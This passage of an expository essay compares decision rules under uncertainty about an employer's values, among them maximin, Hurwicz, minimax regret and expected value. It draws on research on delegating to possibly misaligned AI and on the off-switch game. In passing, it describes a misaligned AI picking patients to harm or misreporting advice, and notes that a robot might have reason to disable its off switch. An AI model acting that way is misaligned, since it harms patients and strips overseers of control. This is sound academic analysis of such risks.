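*Decision Making under Interval Uncertainty* considers breaking ties because, at η = 0.5, the interval [−1, 1] scores the same as a certain 0, although a cautious person would prefer the certain 0. Its theorem allows only two ways to break such ties, always in favour of the narrower interval or always the wider one. Neither helps with the folders, because the two intervals are identical.

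The designers could instead have the assistant discard every dominated option before it applies the criterion. This gives the right answer for the folders, but a small change in the values can undo it. If keeping the folders takes a little extra time, and this lowers the worth of keeping them under v1 and v2 from 10 to 9.9, neither option dominates the other. The criterion still ignores the middle hypothesis, which is also what caused the tie, so it favours destroying the folders at every η below 1, even though doing so gains only 0.1 under v1 and loses 17.9 under v2.

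In *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion*, Pettigrew repairs the rule by putting a weight on every value. The decision maker orders an option's values from lowest to highest, multiplies each by the weight for its place in the order, and adds the results. The weights sum to 1. Suppose they are 0.6 for the lowest value, 0.1 for the middle one and 0.3 for the highest. Keeping the folders at no extra cost scores −0.8, and destroying them scores −2.6. Among the three original actions, tidying scores highest, at 0.9, compared with 0 for doing nothing and −1.2 for reorganising. As long as no weight is zero, an option that dominates another always scores higher.

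Pettigrew derives this rule from conditions that omit coarse-graining invariance. One of the conditions he adds is that if f is as good as g, and f′ is as good as g′, then f + f′ is as good as g + g′. This is stronger than he needs, because his proof adds only options that rank the hypotheses in the same order. Restricting the condition to such options allows unequal weights. With two hypotheses, the unrestricted condition forces the rule to be a plain average. His rule scores (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same, but adding (1, 0) to each gives (1, 1) and (2, 0), which score the same only if both weights are one half. Additivity failed for the assistant's two jobs because they also ranked the hypotheses in different orders, with one doing well where the other did badly.

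The repair makes the score depend on how finely the designers divide the hypotheses. If they split v3 in two, they need four weights instead of three, and the ranking may change. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, argues that all plausible rules for choosing under ignorance have this dependence, so it isn't a reason to reject equal probabilities in particular. In a reply, Wolfgang Schwarz notes that the force of the argument depends on conditions that many people have contested. He adds that symmetry between states is plausible only for someone who has no probabilities, and obviously absurd otherwise.

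An AI assistant that has watched its employer for a month usually has some evidence about which hypothesis is more likely. The conditions that make only the extremes count would require it to ignore that evidence.

### Who should set η

None of these derivations gives η a value. The usual proposal is to infer it from a person's choices. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's puzzle, a bet on the urn with 40 to 60 black balls has a Hurwicz score of 60 − 20η, so someone who prefers the $50 bet on the known urn must have an η above 0.5.

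Varying the known urn gives a more precise figure. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve ran experiments to find the known chance of drawing a red ball at which people became indifferent between a risky bet and an uncertain one. They used the results to test how well maximin, the Hurwicz criterion and other principles predict people's choices. If a person is indifferent between a known chance of 0.4 and a chance that may be anything from 0 to 1, her η under the Hurwicz criterion is 0.6.

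Hope, Kosheleva and Kreinovich observe in *What If We Only Know Hurwicz's Optimism-Pessimism Parameter with Interval Uncertainty?* that one person's choices may fit different weights on different occasions. Suppose the employer's past decisions fit values of η from 0.6 to 0.9. Tidying, with the interval [−1, 4], then scores between −0.5 and 1. Hope and colleagues treat those scores as a new interval and apply the same range of weights again, which narrows it to [−0.35, 0.1]. Repeating this converges on a single number, the score for a weight equal to the lowest η divided by 1 minus the width of the range. Here that weight is 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86, so the assistant does nothing. With the midpoint of the range, 0.75, it would have tidied. The method treats an inconsistent person who leans towards caution as more cautious than her average choice.

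Huynh, Hu and colleagues extend the Hurwicz approach to group decisions in *On Decision Making under Interval Uncertainty*. Two people who share the archive might have different values of η, say 0.3 and 0.7. They would then disagree about whether to reorganise even though they agreed on every interval in the table, and more information about the range couldn't settle the disagreement.

It is also unclear whether a weight measured in experiments with urns should guide decisions about somebody's files, let alone an AI system whose mistakes would harm people who never took part in those experiments. If η expresses an attitude to risk, the people who would bear the loss have the best claim to set it. If it expresses how likely the bad hypotheses are, evidence about the employer should change it, but then η is a crude substitute for probabilities, which Hurwicz assumed nobody had. Designers can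 avoid false precision by first working out the values of η at which the rule's choice changes. In the office example, they need to know only whether η is below 0.46, above 0.8 or in between.

### Delegating to an AI that may be hostile

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) apply the criterion to a human's decision rather than an AI's. A designer must decide how much freedom to give an AI in choosing which patients receive a risky treatment. The designer doesn't know whether the AI is aligned and tries to maximise the designer's payoff, or misaligned and tries to minimise it.

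The designer knows what each outcome is worth: 1 for treating a patient who benefits, −1 for treating a patient who doesn't, and 0 for leaving a patient untreated. The range therefore comes from the AI's unknown aims and from facts about the patients, not from competing hypotheses about values. This means the results are not direct evidence that an AI could guide itself by the criterion, although they have the advantage of not depending on the AI's willingness to follow a rule.

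Patients belong to groups, such as age groups, and the designer knows the share p of each group that would benefit. The AI also receives further information, such as genetic markers or medical images, but the designer doesn't know how this information relates to success. The designer can limit the AI in two ways. One is to fix a treatment rate, the share of each group that the AI must select for treatment. The other is to restrict the information so that, whatever it reveals about a patient, the chance of success stays within chosen bounds.

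In the best case, the information is as useful as these limits allow and the AI is aligned. In the worst case, the information is equally suited to doing harm and the AI is misaligned. The designer maximises a weighted average of the payoffs in these two cases, with weight η on the worst case and 1 − η on the best.

Suppose 8 of the 18 patients in a group would benefit from treatment, a success rate of 4/9. The designer sets no bounds on the information and has the AI choose 8 patients to treat. An aligned AI may choose exactly the 8 who would benefit, for a total payoff of 8. A misaligned AI may choose 8 of the other 10, for a total of −8. Averaged over all 18 patients, the payoffs are 4/9 and −4/9. With a weight of η = 5/8 on the worst case, the score is 5/8 × (−4/9) + 3/8 × 4/9 = −1/9. Treating nobody scores 0, so the designer does better to exclude the AI.

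A lower treatment rate reduces the possible gain and the possible loss equally. If we plot the best-case payoff against the worst-case payoff, the pairs that no other choice improves on form a straight line with a slope of −1. With the worst case given first, the line runs from (0, 0) for complete distrust to (−4/9, 4/9) for full reliance. The slope is the same for groups in which most patients benefit. A designer who distrusts the AI treats everyone in these groups and gets 2p − 1, while relying on the AI can raise or lower that payoff by 1 − p. Without bounds on the information, then, the designer relies fully on the AI if η is below 1/2 and distrusts it completely if η is above 1/2.

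Bounds on the information do improve the score. Suppose the designer supplies only information that puts every patient's chance of success between 1/3 and 1, and sets a treatment rate of 1/6, or 3 patients out of 18. In the best case, the AI identifies 3 patients who are certain to benefit, for a total of 3. In the worst case, it chooses 3 patients with a chance of 1/3 each, so that one benefits and two don't, for a total of −1. The payoffs per patient are 1/6 and −1/18, and the score at η = 5/8 is 5/8 × (−1/18) + 3/8 × 1/6 = 1/36, so using the AI is now better than shutting it out, even though the designer puts more weight on the worst case than on the best.

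The bounds determine the treatment rate. If some patients have a chance of 1 and the rest have a chance of 1/3, those with a chance of 1 can make up at most 1/6 of the group, because the average must be 4/9. Fudenberg and Liang prove that these bounds and this rate are the best choice for η = 5/8. For a success rate p below 1/2, the best lower bound is 1 − √((1 − p)/(2η)) as long as η lies between (1 − p)/2 and 1/(2(1 − p)). The designer sets no bounds when η is below that range and stops relying on the AI when η is above it. With p = 4/9, the designer stops relying on the AI at η = 0.9, so the switch at 1/2 holds only when the information is unrestricted.

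The best bounds are also lopsided. Where treatment usually fails, the designer should let the AI learn who is sure to benefit but limit what it can learn about who is sure not to, since a misaligned AI would use that to pick its victims. Where treatment usually works, the advice is reversed. A designer can protect a group best if its success rate is near 1/2, because the lower bound can't rise above the group's average. In general, reliance ends at η = 1/(1 + 2|p − 1/2|), which gives the following results for Fudenberg and Liang's three age groups:

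| Age group | Success rate | η at which the designer stops relying on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 4/9 | 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 7/10 | 0.71 |
| 75+ | 1/10 | 0.56 |

In an earlier version of the paper, which Fudenberg and Liang released in September 2025, the AI reported how the extra information related to success. The designer then treated everyone who seemed to have at least a 50% chance of benefiting, so the treatment rate was not fixed. In one of that version's examples, 40% of patients would benefit, and a lying AI could get the designer to treat the other 60%, for a payoff of −0.6. Fixing the rate at 40% limits the loss to 0.4 and leaves the best case at 0.4.

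The model assumes that the designer can find or construct information with any desired bounds, and that the bounds are correct. If the 3 selected patients could in fact have no chance of success, the worst-case total would be −3 instead of −1, and the score at η = 5/8 would be negative. The model also assumes that the AI is either wholly aligned or wholly hostile, and that the designer decides once, without learning from the results.

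In the office example, the assistant can also improve its options before anyone argues about η. If it first copied the archive, so that a mistaken reorganisation could be undone with a loss of only 2, the interval for reorganising would be [−2, 10] and the score would be 10 − 12η. The assistant would then reorganise at any η below 0.83, rather than only below 0.46 without the copy.

### Clipping advice to a trust region

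Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, ask how a person should use advice from an AI that may be misaligned. With a known probability q, the adviser is aligned and truthfully reports its beliefs about the state of the world. Otherwise it may send any message at all. The person chooses the way of responding that maximises

q × (expected payoff from truthful reports) + (1 − q) × (lowest expected payoff over all ways of misreporting).

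Dworczak and Smolin took the form of this expression from the Hurwicz criterion, replacing η with 1 − q. The person plans for the worst messages because she can't rule any out, but Dworczak and Smolin don't claim that a misaligned adviser would be hostile.

A person's best response to advice provably always amounts to choosing a trust region, a set of reported beliefs that she takes at face value. She replaces any report outside the region with the closest belief on its boundary, where distance depends on how much acting on the wrong belief would reduce her payoff. For example, if her trust region for the probability that a statement is true runs from 0.2 to 0.8, she treats a report of 0.97 as 0.8. This limits the effect of extreme advice, which could do the most damage if it were false.

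When there are only two possible states, the region shrinks to the person's prior belief if q is 1/2 or less, so she ignores the adviser. Fudenberg and Liang's model with unrestricted information has the same threshold. With more states, the threshold can be much lower. Suppose there are ten equally likely states and an aligned adviser knows the true one. To make the reports worthless, a misaligned adviser must name each of the nine false states as often as an aligned one names the true state, which is impossible once q exceeds 1/10. The advice can then be useful even if the adviser is misaligned 85% of the time, provided any information would help the person's decision. If she has only two actions and no information of her own, she should generally either accept every report or ignore them all.

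The two models also differ on what to tell the AI. Fudenberg and Liang's designer chooses which information to give the AI, because the AI makes the selection. Dworczak and Smolin's decision maker never gains from disclosing her private information, since she can combine it with the advice herself. She also needs a value for q, so the weight she puts on the worst case depends on evidence about the adviser rather than on her temperament.

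## The case for limiting regret

Maximin and the Hurwicz criterion score each action by its own worst and best values. Minimax regret compares it with the other actions the assistant could have taken. The regret of action a under hypothesis v is

regret(a, v) = (highest v(b) over all available actions b) − v(a).

The rule picks the action whose largest regret over the hypotheses is smallest. In the office example, the best available worth is 10 under v1, 6 under v2 and 0 under v3, which gives these regrets:

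| Action | v1 | v2 | v3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Tidy a little | 6 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Reorganise the archive | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The assistant therefore tidies. Under maximin, it would do nothing, because maximin counts only the harm of acting, whereas regret treats a missed gain of 10 as a loss of 10. The assistant can limit regret further by choosing at random. If it tidies with a probability of 8/13 and otherwise reorganises, its average regret is about 3.7 under both v1 and v3, and lower under v2.

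Regret also handles the old folders better than the Hurwicz criterion, which favoured destroying them even when keeping them took only a little extra time. If those are the only two options, destroying the folders has a regret of 17.9 under v2, while keeping them never has a regret above 0.1. Each regret is a difference between two values under the same hypothesis, so adding a constant to every value in a column doesn't change it, though changing the column's unit does.

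### Savage's correction of Wald

The statistician Leonard Savage discussed the rule in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), which began as a review of Wald's book. According to Giocoli's *From Wald to Savage* (2011), Savage objected that Wald had failed to distinguish negative income from loss. Negative income is what an act earns, with the sign reversed. Loss is the difference between the most that any act could have earned in the actual state of the world and what the chosen act earned. The two are equal only if the best act earns zero, which in the office example happens only under v3.

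Minimising the largest negative income amounts to maximin. Savage considered this ultra-pessimistic and wrote that nobody had seriously justified it. He also noticed that it can make evidence worthless to the decision maker, which matters when a cautious system must decide whether a question is worth asking. He preferred to apply the minimax rule to loss, which he half-heartedly renamed "regret" in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

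Savage defended the rule for use by groups. He thought an individual always has some probabilities for the possible states and so doesn't need it. The members of a group may have different probabilities, with no reason to favour any one member's. Minimax then keeps "the greatest violence done to anyone's opinion" as small as possible. Suppose three colleagues share the archive and each is certain of a different hypothesis. If the assistant tidies, they give up 6, 3 and 1 by their own standards, and every other single action would make at least one of them give up 6 or more. The group also doesn't have to decide in advance whose opinion is legitimate, as long as every opinion is reasonable. Savage admitted that it is hard to say which opinions are reasonable.

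By 1961 he was calling the minimax theory of statistics "an acknowledged failure", and Regan and Boutilier credit him with suggesting the regret criterion but not with endorsing it. Their own reason for using it is that it helps a system decide what to ask its user.

### A game against an adversary

Regan and Boutilier study Markov decision processes, the standard model of tasks with many steps. At each step the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new situation. The agent knows the probabilities of these moves, but only a lower and an upper bound on each reward.

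They describe a policy by how often it uses each combination of situation and action. If f lists these frequencies, with later steps counting for less, and r lists the rewards, the policy is worth r·f, the sum of each reward times its frequency. They then define minimax regret in three stages:

- R(f, r) = max over g of (r·g − r·f)
- MR(f) = max over r of R(f, r)
- MMR = min over f of MR(f)

The first line is the regret of policy f when the rewards are r, where g is a rival policy. In the second line, an imaginary adversary picks the rewards within the bounds that make this regret largest, and the agent chooses the policy that keeps this largest regret as small as possible. If the resulting regret is δ, no policy can beat the chosen one by more than δ, provided the true rewards lie within the bounds.

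There are far too many pairs of rewards and rival policies to check one by one, so the algorithm keeps a short list and alternates between two steps. First, it finds the policy whose maximum regret over the listed pairs is lowest. Then it searches all possible pairs for the one that gives this policy the most regret. If that regret is higher than the policy's regret on every listed pair, the algorithm adds the new pair to the list and repeats both steps. Otherwise, it stops.

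The office example, without random choices, takes only a few rounds. If the list starts with v1 and its best action, the assistant reorganises the archive. The adversary then adds v3 paired with doing nothing, which gives reorganising a regret of 8. Tidying is the best action against both pairs, with a largest regret of 6. No hypothesis gives tidying a higher regret, so the search ends without using v2.

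### Why regret does not split across time steps

Maximin is easier to calculate than minimax regret. When every reward has its own separate bounds, the worst case for any policy is that all rewards are at their lower bounds. A planner can use those bounds and solve one step at a time, working backwards from the last. For regret, the worst-case rewards are low where the agent goes and high where the alternative policy would take it, so they depend on two complete policies.

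Treating each step separately would also give the adversary too much power, because the adversary could change the rewards between steps. Suppose the archive fills two rooms, the assistant deals with them on successive days, and the values in the office table apply to each room. The same hypothesis is true on both days. The assistant's best plan is to reorganise one room and tidy the other, which has a total regret of 6 under v1, 3 under v2 and 9 under v3, whereas tidying both rooms has a regret of 12 under v1.

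Adding up each day's largest regret reverses this. The mixed plan then has a total regret of 8 + 6 = 14, as though v3 were true on the day of the reorganisation and v1 on the other. Tidying both rooms still has a total of 12, so the assistant would tidy both. Maximin doesn't have this problem here, because v3 is the worst case for both tidying and reorganising.

Regan and Boutilier calculate regret over whole policies, using one consistent set of rewards. The adversary's search takes the most computation because it needs a yes-or-no variable for every combination of situation and action. Computing time grows faster than the number of situations, so the exact method is practical only for small problems. Maximin requires only two linear programs (optimisation problems that standard software solves quickly).

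Allowing fractions in place of the yes-or-no variables makes the search much faster. In tests on random problems, the resulting error in the minimax regret averaged well under 10%. But the shortcut can underestimate the regret, so its result is no longer a guaranteed upper limit.

### Which rewards are worth asking about

The bounds usually leave some regret, which the system can reduce by asking the yes-or-no questions described earlier. Regan and Boutilier compare two ways of choosing which reward to ask about. One picks the widest interval. The other, called the current solution strategy, multiplies the width of each interval by how often the agent's policy or the adversary's policy uses that reward, and picks the highest product. This avoids questions about wide intervals in situations that neither policy reaches, which have no effect on the current regret.

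They tested each strategy with maximin and with minimax regret on 20 randomly generated problems. Each problem had 10 situations and 5 actions, and so 50 unknown rewards. A simulated user answered according to the true rewards. After every answer, they measured the policy's worst-case value, its largest possible regret, and its true regret, meaning how much worse it was than the best policy under the true rewards.

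Minimax regret with the current solution strategy did very well on all three. On average, it reduced the largest possible regret to zero, proving the policy optimal, in fewer than 100 questions, or less than two per reward. It found a nearly optimal policy in fewer than 50, although proving this took longer. The minimax regret policies also had much lower true regret than the maximin policies.

The system reached these results without asking about most of the rewards, though it asked up to eight questions about a few important ones. At the end, the intervals still had 67.8% of their original total width, compared with 15.6% when the system always asked about the widest interval.

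The second test used the two-server problem mentioned earlier, which has 900 combinations. Both the largest possible regret and the true regret fell almost to zero within 200 questions. The system asked about only 12% of the combinations on average, compared with 68% for maximin with the same questioning strategy. With the faster approximation, each calculation took less than three seconds.

Except in the early stages, minimax regret even beat maximin on worst-case value, which is what maximin optimises. Its advantage came from leading to more useful questions, since by definition no rule can achieve a better worst case than maximin from the same information. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for using regret to choose questions than for using it to choose a final action. They also measured success by true regret, which favours a rule designed to limit regret.

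Unlike real users, the simulated users never made mistakes. Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini (2015), in *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains*, criticise earlier methods based on minimax regret for being unable to handle inaccurate or contradictory answers. If a method treats every answer as a firm bound, one careless "no" can permanently exclude the true reward.

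### Asking about side effects

A robot may know its goal but not what it is allowed to disturb while pursuing it. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) divide the features of the robot's surroundings into those it may change, those it must leave alone and those it isn't sure it may change. The robot treats the uncertain ones as forbidden until the user says otherwise.

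In their example, the robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. It could cross a clean carpet, go through a door after moving one of two boxes, or take a longer way round the boxes to the same door. Another box and another door are never worth asking about, because no best route would disturb them, whatever the user permits. An algorithm finds the relevant features by planning the best route, forbidding combinations of the features that the route changes, and planning again until it finds no new features.

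The robot may interrupt the user only once, to ask about at most k features. A question's regret is how much better the robot could have done by asking a different one, assuming the worst case about what the user allows.

Suppose the route across the carpet takes 5 minutes, the one through the door takes 8, and a route already known to be safe takes 20. The robot can ask about one feature. If it asks about the carpet, the worst outcome is that the carpet is forbidden and the robot takes the safe route when the door was allowed, which wastes 20 − 8 = 12 minutes. If it asks about the door, the worst outcome is that the door is forbidden and the robot takes the safe route when the carpet was allowed, which wastes 20 − 5 = 15 minutes. It should ask about the carpet because the most it could waste is smaller.

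Zhang and colleagues tested their method in 1,500 trials on a six-by-six grid with ten carpets in random places. The robot didn't know which carpets, if any, it was allowed to dirty, but it always had one safe path. Like an exhaustive search, the method always found a question with the smallest possible maximum regret. It took much less time than the search as the number of carpets the robot could ask about (k) grew. A greedy method, which builds up the question step by step, often did equally well when k was small but did worse when k was larger. Even random questions worked well when k was close to the number of unknown features. Careful selection made the most difference when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets.

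In this design, the robot is cautious because it treats unknown features as forbidden. It uses regret only to choose its questions, so a badly chosen question may leave it with a slow route but can't lead it to break something. This assumes that the robot has an accurate model of its surroundings and that the user answers correctly. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* covers the case where the robot has no route it knows to be safe. The aim there is to ask about as few side effects as possible before finding a safe policy or proving that none exists.

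### When a regret bound cannot be reused

An action has low regret if it is nearly as good as any available alternative, and establishing this may take very little knowledge of what somebody wants. If the employer's answers ruled out v3, reorganising the archive would have no regret, because it is best under both v1 and v2, and the assistant could stop asking. But v1 and v2 disagree about the old folders, so if shredding them became possible later, the earlier result wouldn't help the assistant decide whether to do it.

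In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) decided against minimax regret. They wanted to learn how people weigh six aims of the US system for allocating donor hearts, including years of life gained, survival on the waiting list and access for disadvantaged patients. The possible allocation policies change with the supply of donors, the patients and medical practice. A bound on regret for one set of policies generally doesn't carry over to another, but an accurate estimate of the weights does, so they estimated the weights instead. People compared outcomes until the estimate was accurate, which took about 40 questions per person for 26 participants.

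They also show how regret could serve this purpose. Suppose that a person's weights u and the estimated weights û are both lists of six numbers, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. Let the menu contain every outcome that can be written as a list of this kind, whether or not any real policy could produce it. The best outcome for the person is then u itself, with a worth of 1, and the regret from choosing û is

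1 − û·u = ½ × (distance between û and u)².

Over this complete menu, regret can be small only if the weights are nearly right. For the weights to be within 0.05 of the right ones, the largest regret has to be no more than 0.00125.

In simulations, the new method reached its target with fewer questions than a minimax regret method adapted in this way. This doesn't contradict Regan and Boutilier's results, because the target was to learn the weights precisely, and a system can make one good decision without doing that.

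### An option nobody chooses

The dependence on the menu is also the source of the main objection to minimax regret. Suppose the assistant gains a fourth option, to scan the whole archive and shred the paper. This is worth 14 under v1 and −20 under each of the other two hypotheses. The regrets become:

| Action | v1 | v2 | v3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 14 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
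| Tidy a little | 10 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Reorganise the archive | 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Scan and shred | 0 | 26 | 20 | 26 |

The assistant doesn't choose the new option, but it now reorganises the archive instead of tidying. It has learned nothing about the employer, and the three original actions are worth what they were before. This switch violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding an option shouldn't change the choice among the old ones unless the new option is chosen. Maximin and the Hurwicz criterion satisfy the condition, because an action's score under either rule depends only on that action.

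The rule's choices can even form a cycle when it compares actions in pairs. Suppose actions A, B and C are worth (0, 1, 3), (3, 0, 1) and (1, 3, 0) under the three hypotheses. With only A and B available, A's largest regret is 3 and B's is 2, so the rule picks B. By the same calculation, it picks C over B, and A over C.

This means that whoever supplies an AI system's options can influence its choice by adding a bad one. If the system generates its own options, its decision may depend on which reckless plans its search happens to find.

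According to Giocoli, Savage answered that the change makes sense for a group, because some members may prefer the new option and a fair compromise should take account of what they now give up. In the office example, the colleague who is certain of v1 now gives up 10 instead of 6 if the assistant tidies, while nobody gives up more than 8 if it reorganises. This defence is reasonable when the hypotheses represent people who disagree. It is much weaker for a single employer, since v1 is then only a guess about her values and not the view of someone who is owed a fair compromise.

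Regan and Boutilier give a reason that also applies to one person. Regret penalises a policy under a given set of rewards only if another policy would have done better under those same rewards. If missed opportunities should count, a new opportunity can change how much the assistant misses by tidying. A critic can accept this and still ask why an opportunity the assistant is right to refuse should affect its choice among the others.

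Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats violations of the independence condition as the mark of perceived ambiguity in a person's choices. If each hypothesis has a single probability, an action's average regret is the average worth of the best available action under each hypothesis, minus the average worth of the action itself. The first term is the same for every action on the menu, so the action with the lowest average regret also has the highest average worth, and adding an option can't change the order of the others. The ranking can therefore depend on the menu only when the hypotheses lack single probabilities, but this doesn't show that the assistant ought to accept that dependence.

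Designers can remove the dependence by measuring regret against a fixed standard, as Zilberstein and colleagues do with their complete menu. If the standards for v1, v2 and v3 stay at 10, 6 and 0 after the fourth option appears, the assistant still tidies. However, the rule is then maximin with the zero points of the three columns moved to 10, 6 and 0, and someone has to justify those numbers. Designers can instead recalculate regret whenever the assistant gets a new tool, and accept that the tool may change what the assistant does even if the assistant never uses it.

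## The case for putting probabilities on values

If the office assistant has a probability for each value hypothesis, it can rank its actions by their average worth. The expected value of an action a is

EV(a) = sum over v of p(v) × v(a),

where p(v) is the probability that hypothesis v is correct. Bayesians hold that a rational agent should always choose the action with the highest expected value and should revise its probabilities as evidence comes in. Their name comes from Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century clergyman whose theorem gives the rule for the revision.

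Expected value avoids several faults of the conservative rules. Adding an option can't change the order of the others, and every hypothesis counts in proportion to its probability, including those in the middle. When keeping the old folders was 0.1 worse than destroying them under v1 and 17.9 better under v2, the Hurwicz criterion still favoured destroying them. An assistant that maximises expected value keeps them unless v1 is more than 179 times as likely as v2.

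But somebody has to supply the probabilities. Suppose v3 has probability p, and v1 and v2 share the rest equally. Tidying is then worth 3.5 − 4.5p on average, and reorganising is worth 8 − 16p. The assistant reorganises if p is below 0.39, tidies if p is between 0.39 and 0.78, and does nothing if p is above 0.78.

### Harsanyi's two jobs

In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls argued that people would follow maximin if they had to choose their society's basic institutions without knowing what place they would have in it. The economist John Harsanyi made the best-known case against maximin in his review of the book, *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), arguing that the rule fails even in everyday life.

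In his example, someone who lives in New York is offered a tedious, badly paid job there and an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago. She can take the Chicago job only if she flies there.

| | The plane crashes | The plane arrives |
|---|---|---|
| New York job | Poor job, alive | Poor job, alive |
| Chicago job | Dead | Excellent job, alive |

The worst that can happen if she takes the Chicago job is that she dies in a plane crash, so maximin requires her to stay in New York, however much she wants the other job. Suppose the poor job is worth 0 to her, the excellent job 10 and death −100,000. By expected value, she should fly if the chance of a crash is below about 1 in 10,000. Under maximin, she should stay whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in a billion. Harsanyi considered it extremely irrational to let behaviour depend entirely on such a remote possibility. He added that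 a person who took maximin seriously could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married. He granted that the rule sometimes gives sensible advice, but only when the action it picks also has an expected utility at or near the maximum.

But airlines have accident records, and Wald proposed his rule for people without a prior. Harsanyi answered that nobody can avoid using probabilities, at least implicitly. Suppose you can choose to receive either $100 if candidate X wins an election or $100 if X loses. Refusing both bets would be foolish, since they are free. If you take the first, you act as though X has at least an even chance of winning, and if you take the second, you act as though X has at most an even chance. On this view, someone who follows maximin in effect gives the worst possibility a probability of one, or nearly one.

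A single choice doesn't show that much. With the numbers above, turning down the Chicago job is consistent with any crash probability over about 1 in 10,000. But she would also have to turn down a job worth a million, which is consistent only with a probability of at least 0.91, and better offers would raise that minimum closer to one.

The weaker part of the argument is the step from one choice to many. Any single bet fits some probability, but no probability fits the pairs of bets on Ellsberg's urns. Harsanyi appealed to a theorem that anyone whose choices satisfy a few compelling postulates must act as if maximising expected utility for some set of probabilities. He quoted two of the postulates, that preferences should be transitive and that a better prize at the same odds is better. Gilboa and Schmeidler's cautious bettor satisfies both but rejects independence, one of the postulates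 Harsanyi called more technical but equally compelling. His example is therefore decisive against maximin where probabilities are available, but it doesn't show that they always are. It also doesn't rule out intermediate rules. Cohen and Hutter's agent, which ignores its least probable models, could board the plane, although it needs probabilities to decide which models to ignore.

### How many hypotheses are there?

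The simplest way to get probabilities without evidence is to make them equal. This is the principle of indifference. Splitting v3 in two was enough to change the assistant's choice under equal weights, and further splits would change it again:

| Versions of v3 | Total weight on v3 | Do nothing | Tidy a little | Reorganise | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2 | 2.67 | Reorganise |
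| 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.25 | 0 | Tidy a little |
| 8 | 4/5 | 0 | −0.1 | −4.8 | Do nothing |

A designer could thus get any of the three actions by describing one hypothesis in more or less detail.

Harsanyi used equal probabilities too. In his version of Rawls's thought experiment, a person judges a society as if she had the same chance of being each of its n members. He justified this by the principle of indifference and by the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight. The moral principle works well for people because a society has a definite number of members. If v1, v2 and v3 are the views of three colleagues who share the archive, equal weights give each an equal say, and splitting v3 would count one colleague twice. With a single employer, nothing comparable determines how many hypotheses there are.

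A Bayesian can reply that the method doesn't require equal weights. If v3 deserves a probability of one third, its two versions should get one sixth each, and the assistant still reorganises. This is correct, but the original third still needs a justification. Evidence can justify a probability, since a month of watching the employer use her piles should count for far more than how somebody drew up the list. Before that month, the assistant's choice rests on a number that nobody has good grounds for.

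### The off-switch game

Uncertainty about values makes no difference to a planner that maximises expected value and can learn nothing more about what people want. Such a planner can replace all its candidate reward functions with their average and behave exactly as before. The uncertainty can matter if the planner can still learn about those values from a person's behaviour. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used this to explain why a robot might let people switch it off.

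The robot wants to maximise a human's utility and is considering one action, which is worth U to her. She knows U, but the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for her to either let it proceed or press the off switch.

A rational human lets the robot proceed when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting beats the better of the other two moves by

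Δ = min{ P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] }.

The first term is the expected benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the expected harm it would risk by acting at once. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse. If the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, waiting is strictly better.

Suppose the assistant can propose the reorganisation and wait for an answer. Waiting is worth 10 under v1, 6 under v2 and 0 under v3, where the employer would refuse. With equal weights, waiting averages 5.33, compared with 2.67 for going ahead. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.37 and 0.03, waiting is still better, but only by 0.24.

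In this ideal case, the assistant doesn't need probabilities to see that it should wait. Waiting does at least as well as every other action under all three hypotheses, so minimax regret also recommends it, as does the Hurwicz criterion at any η below 1. Maximin ranks waiting and doing nothing equally, since both have a worst case of 0, which illustrates Savage's complaint that maximin can make evidence worthless. With probabilities, the assistant can also work out how much an answer is worth, and therefore what to do if asking has a downside or the employer may be mistaken.

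Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever hypothesis is true. The surer the assistant is of her wishes, the smaller e must be for asking her to be worthwhile. With equal weights, waiting is worth 5.33 − 8e, so the assistant should ask her only when e is below 1/3. With the probabilities 0.6, 0.37 and 0.03, it should ask only when e is below 3%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which costly mistakes are less likely than trivial ones. If the robot's beliefs about U form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

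Δ = σ² × s − |μ| × c.

Here s is the average rate at which the chance of permission rises with U, and c is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more incentive to wait when it is more uncertain, and when the human's answers follow her interests more closely. It has less incentive when it is confident in either direction. Their example of when not to wait is a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler. The car knows that it should drive safely to preschool, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

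In simulations where the robot received a noisy signal of the human's preferences, it produced the most value when its stated uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Deliberately adding more uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

### Where the argument for deferring fails

The result depends on the human's answer being related to U. If the robot regards a press of the off switch as a random event, like a lightning strike, waiting can't be better than both alternatives. The basic model also gives the robot no other way to learn what she wants. With another source of information, it might have reason to disable the switch, find out what she wants, and then decide for itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) represents the learning explicitly, with a robot that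 uses machine-learning models to infer a person's utilities from her preferences. The paper proves earlier results again in this setting and also considers people who can't compare some of their options.

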